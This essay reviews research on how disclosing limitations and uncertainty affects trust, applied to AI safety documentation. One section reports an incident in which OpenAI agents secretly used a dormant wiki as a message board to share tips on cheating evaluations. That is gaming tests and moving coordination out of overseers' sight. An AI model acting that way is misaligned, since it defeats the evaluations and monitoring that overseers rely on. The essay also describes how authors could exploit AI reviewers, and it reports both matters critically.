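| Mixed examples | One of each | 71 |
| Limitation | One of each, plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot | 73 |

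The limitation group, which read about the weakness, trusted the predictions most, but the only statistically significant difference was between this group and the minimal group. The limitation group also estimated the system's accuracy about six points higher than the minimal group did. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the gap between these two groups was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for differences such as how readily people trusted AI beforehand.

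The experiment doesn't show that the warning itself raised trust. The limitation introduction was the mixed introduction plus the warning, and the two differed by only two points, which could easily be chance. The examples and the warning together may have made the introduction seem thorough, but the experiment didn't test that.

The results on calibration are also unclear. Ventura and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from six benchmarks, such as the share of correct predictions among the cases that person saw. The limitation and minimal groups differed significantly on three of the benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy, but the researchers call these differences "inconsistent".

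Each person saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, while the introduction explained about 3%. Part of this gap probably arises because calibration depends on how many of the cases were correct. A trust rating of 70 is exactly right if 70% of the cases were correct, but 20 points off if 90% were. In the raw trust ratings, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction 5.4%.

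People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They got no feedback on which predictions were right, and reviewers of safety documents often lack such feedback too.

An earlier experiment also found that a system's behaviour can outweigh its documentation. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a system that reads facial expressions. Evidence that its training images had accurate labels raised trust, but not when the system showed racial bias.

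The skin-lesion study disclosed a known limitation and demonstrated it with pictures. Readers might respond differently to "We have not tested this", because it gives them no result to look at.

### Numbers cost less trust than vague statements

Psychologists have studied uncertainty about published figures in more depth. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, which measured trust in a figure separately from trust in the people who produced it. In the first experiment, for example, some participants read that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

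The table gives the combined results in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What the text added | Change in trust in the figure | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that the figure was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range slightly lowered people's trust in the figure and left their trust in its source almost unchanged. The vague statement lowered both. In a further test with 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no significant effect on either. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same pattern with COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*).

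Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make readers see a figure as less certain, so a light hedge may go unnoticed. Doubling or halving the width of the range also made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. A reader might therefore react to the chatbot's possible error rate of 1.4% to 31.4% much as they would to a range of 1.4% to 3%. The developer would need to explain that 31.4% means almost one wrong decision in three.

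These experiments apply to untested behaviours only by analogy, because they concern uncertainty about a number. Kerr and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about the evidence behind the number, which writers usually express as a list of caveats. A "not tested" entry belongs in that list. It has no error rate to put a range around, but it can still include numbers, as in "All 4,000 of our test conversations were in English, and 30% of our customers write in Spanish."

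### Clinicians who read a limitations section

Most of these participants were members of the public. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014) tested readers closer to professional reviewers. The 300 participants were clinicians who had published clinical trials, and each received the abstract of a review that favoured a medical treatment. Half of the abstracts included one or two sentences on limitations, such as small samples or unblinded studies.

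Clinicians' average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 when the reviews included limitations and 4.6 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.7 points, so a large loss of confidence is unlikely. Clinicians also rated the reviews with limitations as 0.4 points more rigorous, but that could be chance too.

This result is somewhat reassuring for a writer who fears losing readers' confidence. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants readers' confidence to match the evidence, because small, unblinded studies are a good reason to be less confident in a treatment. The clinicians may have already assumed such problems, which would fit their low average confidence, or they may have read the limitations and ignored them. We can't tell which from the trial. Yavchitz and colleagues also note that their readers were experts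 and that less expert readers might respond differently.

### Admitting a drawback and answering it

Persuasion researchers have long compared messages that mention only one side of an argument with messages that also mention objections. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) describes a meta-analysis of such experiments by Daniel O'Keefe. Compared with one-sided messages, those that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), while those that left the objection unanswered were slightly less persuasive (−0.05 across 65 studies).

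Both effects are tiny. Each explains less than 1% of the variation (the square of its correlation). O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of this and other message choices and concluded that persuaders can't count on such effects in a particular case. Persuasion also differs from trust, since a safety document that persuaded every buyer would still be a bad one if the system were unsafe.

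Still, the direction of the effect suggests a reason to include a restriction in each entry. The statement "We have not tested uploaded files" raises an objection, and adding "so a clerk approves every refund in a chat with a file" answers it.

People judge scientists in a similar way. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies with 702 people, in which participants considered researchers more trustworthy and credible when they criticised their own work. In the second study, the difference came mostly from how participants rated researchers who didn't criticise themselves. Participants also thought better of researchers who committed to reforms and worse of those who rejected them. A developer's promise to run a missing test by August 1 is a comparable commitment, although a company selling a product may not get the same goodwill as a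 scientist.

### Peer reviewers and AI reviewers

Researchers often worry that a frank limitations section will give peer reviewers reasons to reject a paper. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by sending reviewers the same paper with and without the section.

*Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers took 500 papers that stated their limitations and measured how far the reviews raised the same points. Human reviews overlapped with the stated limitations slightly more for weaker papers. This could mean that reviewers use admissions as grounds for rejection, but the researchers suggest instead that human reviewers of strong papers may concentrate on strengths and write less about weaknesses.

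The main finding concerned AI reviewers. Reviews written by GPT-4o matched the authors' stated limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. Three other models from 2024 also repeated the authors' limitations more than people did. Ye and colleagues point out that an author could exploit this in three steps:

1. Before submitting the paper, the author lists a minor weakness, such as a missing experiment on a particular dataset.
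2. While the paper is under review, the author runs that experiment.
3. When the AI review names the weakness, the author has a full answer ready.

The study didn't add or remove limitations, so it doesn't show that listing one improves a paper's chances. Repeating a limitation isn't always a mistake. The weakness may be real, and a human reviewer may leave it out only because the authors have already admitted it.

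These models are old now. *LLM-REVal* (2025) still lists the focus on self-disclosed limitations among the known weaknesses of AI reviewers, but cites earlier work for it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an August audit, found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had provided. These findings are a reason to keep checking AI reviews, but they don't show whether current models repeat authors' limitations as often as GPT-4o did.

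### How minor gaps can hide major ones

A reviewer facing a system card of more than 200 pages may well ask an AI model to list its weaknesses. If the model mostly repeats the developer's own list, the reviewer will learn little about what the developer left out.

The same thing can happen without AI, because reviewers have limited time. Suppose a reviewer can ask the shop five questions, and has thought of ten conditions that the chatbot's document doesn't mention. Two of them, double refunds and hidden instructions in files, could cost a lot of money, but the reviewer doesn't know which two. If the reviewer picks five conditions at random, there is a 78% chance of asking about at least one of the serious ones. But suppose the document also admits three trivial gaps, such as Icelandic poetry, and the reviewer spends three questions on those. Only two questions remain for the ten conditions,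 and the chance falls to 38%.

The shop could produce this result without meaning to mislead anyone, because trivial gaps are the least embarrassing to write down. Every entry on its list would be true, and the shop would look candid.

Reviewers can protect themselves by listing the conditions that worry them before they read the developer's list. Ventura and colleagues cite a related finding that people are less likely to over-rely on AI advice when they must commit to their own answer first. A reviewer who uses an AI model could likewise give it a fixed list of conditions and ask what the document reports about each, instead of asking it to find "the limitations".

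### When an omission comes to light

The comparison so far has been between readers who see an admission and readers who don't. A developer that leaves out a limitation also has to consider what happens if readers find out later.

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this question with 328 UK adults in November 2020. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Both groups then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

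At first, the two groups trusted the representative equally, so admitting uncertainty had not lowered trust. After the new research, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident announcement, leaving them 0.34 standard deviations below the others. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further.

The uncertain announcement was wrong too, since 40% lies outside its range. The two announcements differed in several ways, so the uncertain one's advantage may have come from the explanation or the more cautious wording. Participants also didn't learn that the representative had known about the uncertainty and hidden it. Learning this might have reduced their trust further.

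Batteux and colleagues describe similar research in other fields, with mixed results. After a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible. In a study of geological forecasts, admitting uncertainty made no clear difference. When financial forecasts proved wrong, investors lost trust in forecasters who hadn't acknowledged uncertainty, but the investors didn't withdraw their money. Similarly, a shop might stop believing its chatbot's developer but keep using the chatbot.

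People also report such reactions. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt key information had been missing. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because people can be wrong about what changed their minds, and this group was already sceptical.

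### OpenAI's wiki incident

In September 2026, an omission by OpenAI became public. For about two months, its agents had used a largely dormant German wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

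OpenAI compared the incident to misaligned behaviour it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. Tuoi Tre News (2026) reported in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* that the company also acknowledged that more transparency was needed. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework within weeks. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event. The European Commission later confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it had received it.

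Much of the criticism concerned OpenAI's silence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, accepted that the agents had shown no new capabilities compared with later incidents, but called the decision not to disclose "a very, very bad call". He trusted the company less afterwards, though his opinion of what the agents could do had barely changed, and he wrote that developers could no longer be left to decide whether to report such events. US Representative Pat Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about similar cases after the Hugging Face break-in, and he promised hearings if his party won the House. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws wouldn't have covered these events.

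Reactions to one case can't show an average effect. Unconcerned people had little reason to comment, and some commenters already favoured stricter rules. Nobody can observe how the same people would have responded if OpenAI had reported the incident itself. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and that drew criticism too.

The omission also concerned something the agents had done, whereas a developer that left an untested behaviour out of its documentation could claim, truthfully or not, that it had no result to hide.

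### A study of professional reviewers

None of these experiments involved people whose job is to review AI safety documents. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) came fairly close, with interviews of 30 experts and analysts as they read model cards. One expert said that people without training "don't necessarily know what they're looking out for". The paper recommends designing cards to encourage "productive skepticism", in which readers question a model and adjust their trust to suit their own use. Interviews like these can suggest why readers miss a gap, but they can't measure how much an admission changes trust.

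A randomised experiment could. Researchers would first choose several AI systems and privately test each under a condition its safety document doesn't cover, such as Spanish. Some systems should do well under that condition and others badly, so that distrust isn't always the right answer. Auditors, regulators and corporate buyers would then each read one version of a system's document:

- It doesn't mention Spanish.
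- It warns that the system "may produce errors".
- It states that nobody tested Spanish.
- It states this and adds a restriction, such as approval by a clerk.
- It lists three trivial gaps and leaves out Spanish.

Each reviewer would estimate the system's error rate in Spanish, rate the honesty of the document's authors, and decide whether to approve the system, restrict it or ask for more tests. The estimate would measure trust in the system, the honesty rating would measure trust in the authors, and the gap between the estimated and true error rates would measure calibration. The researchers would then reveal the true rate, tell some reviewers that the developer had known it all along, and ask for the honesty rating again.

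Recruitment would be the main difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the vaccine experiment, 0.34, would take about 138 people per version, or roughly 690 for all five. Yavchitz and colleagues had to invite 4,807 researchers to get 300 participants, and at that rate the study would need about 11,000 invitations. There may not be that many professional reviewers of AI safety documents. Fewer would be needed if each reviewer read documents for several different systems, but nobody should see two versions of the same document, since they might guess what the study was about.
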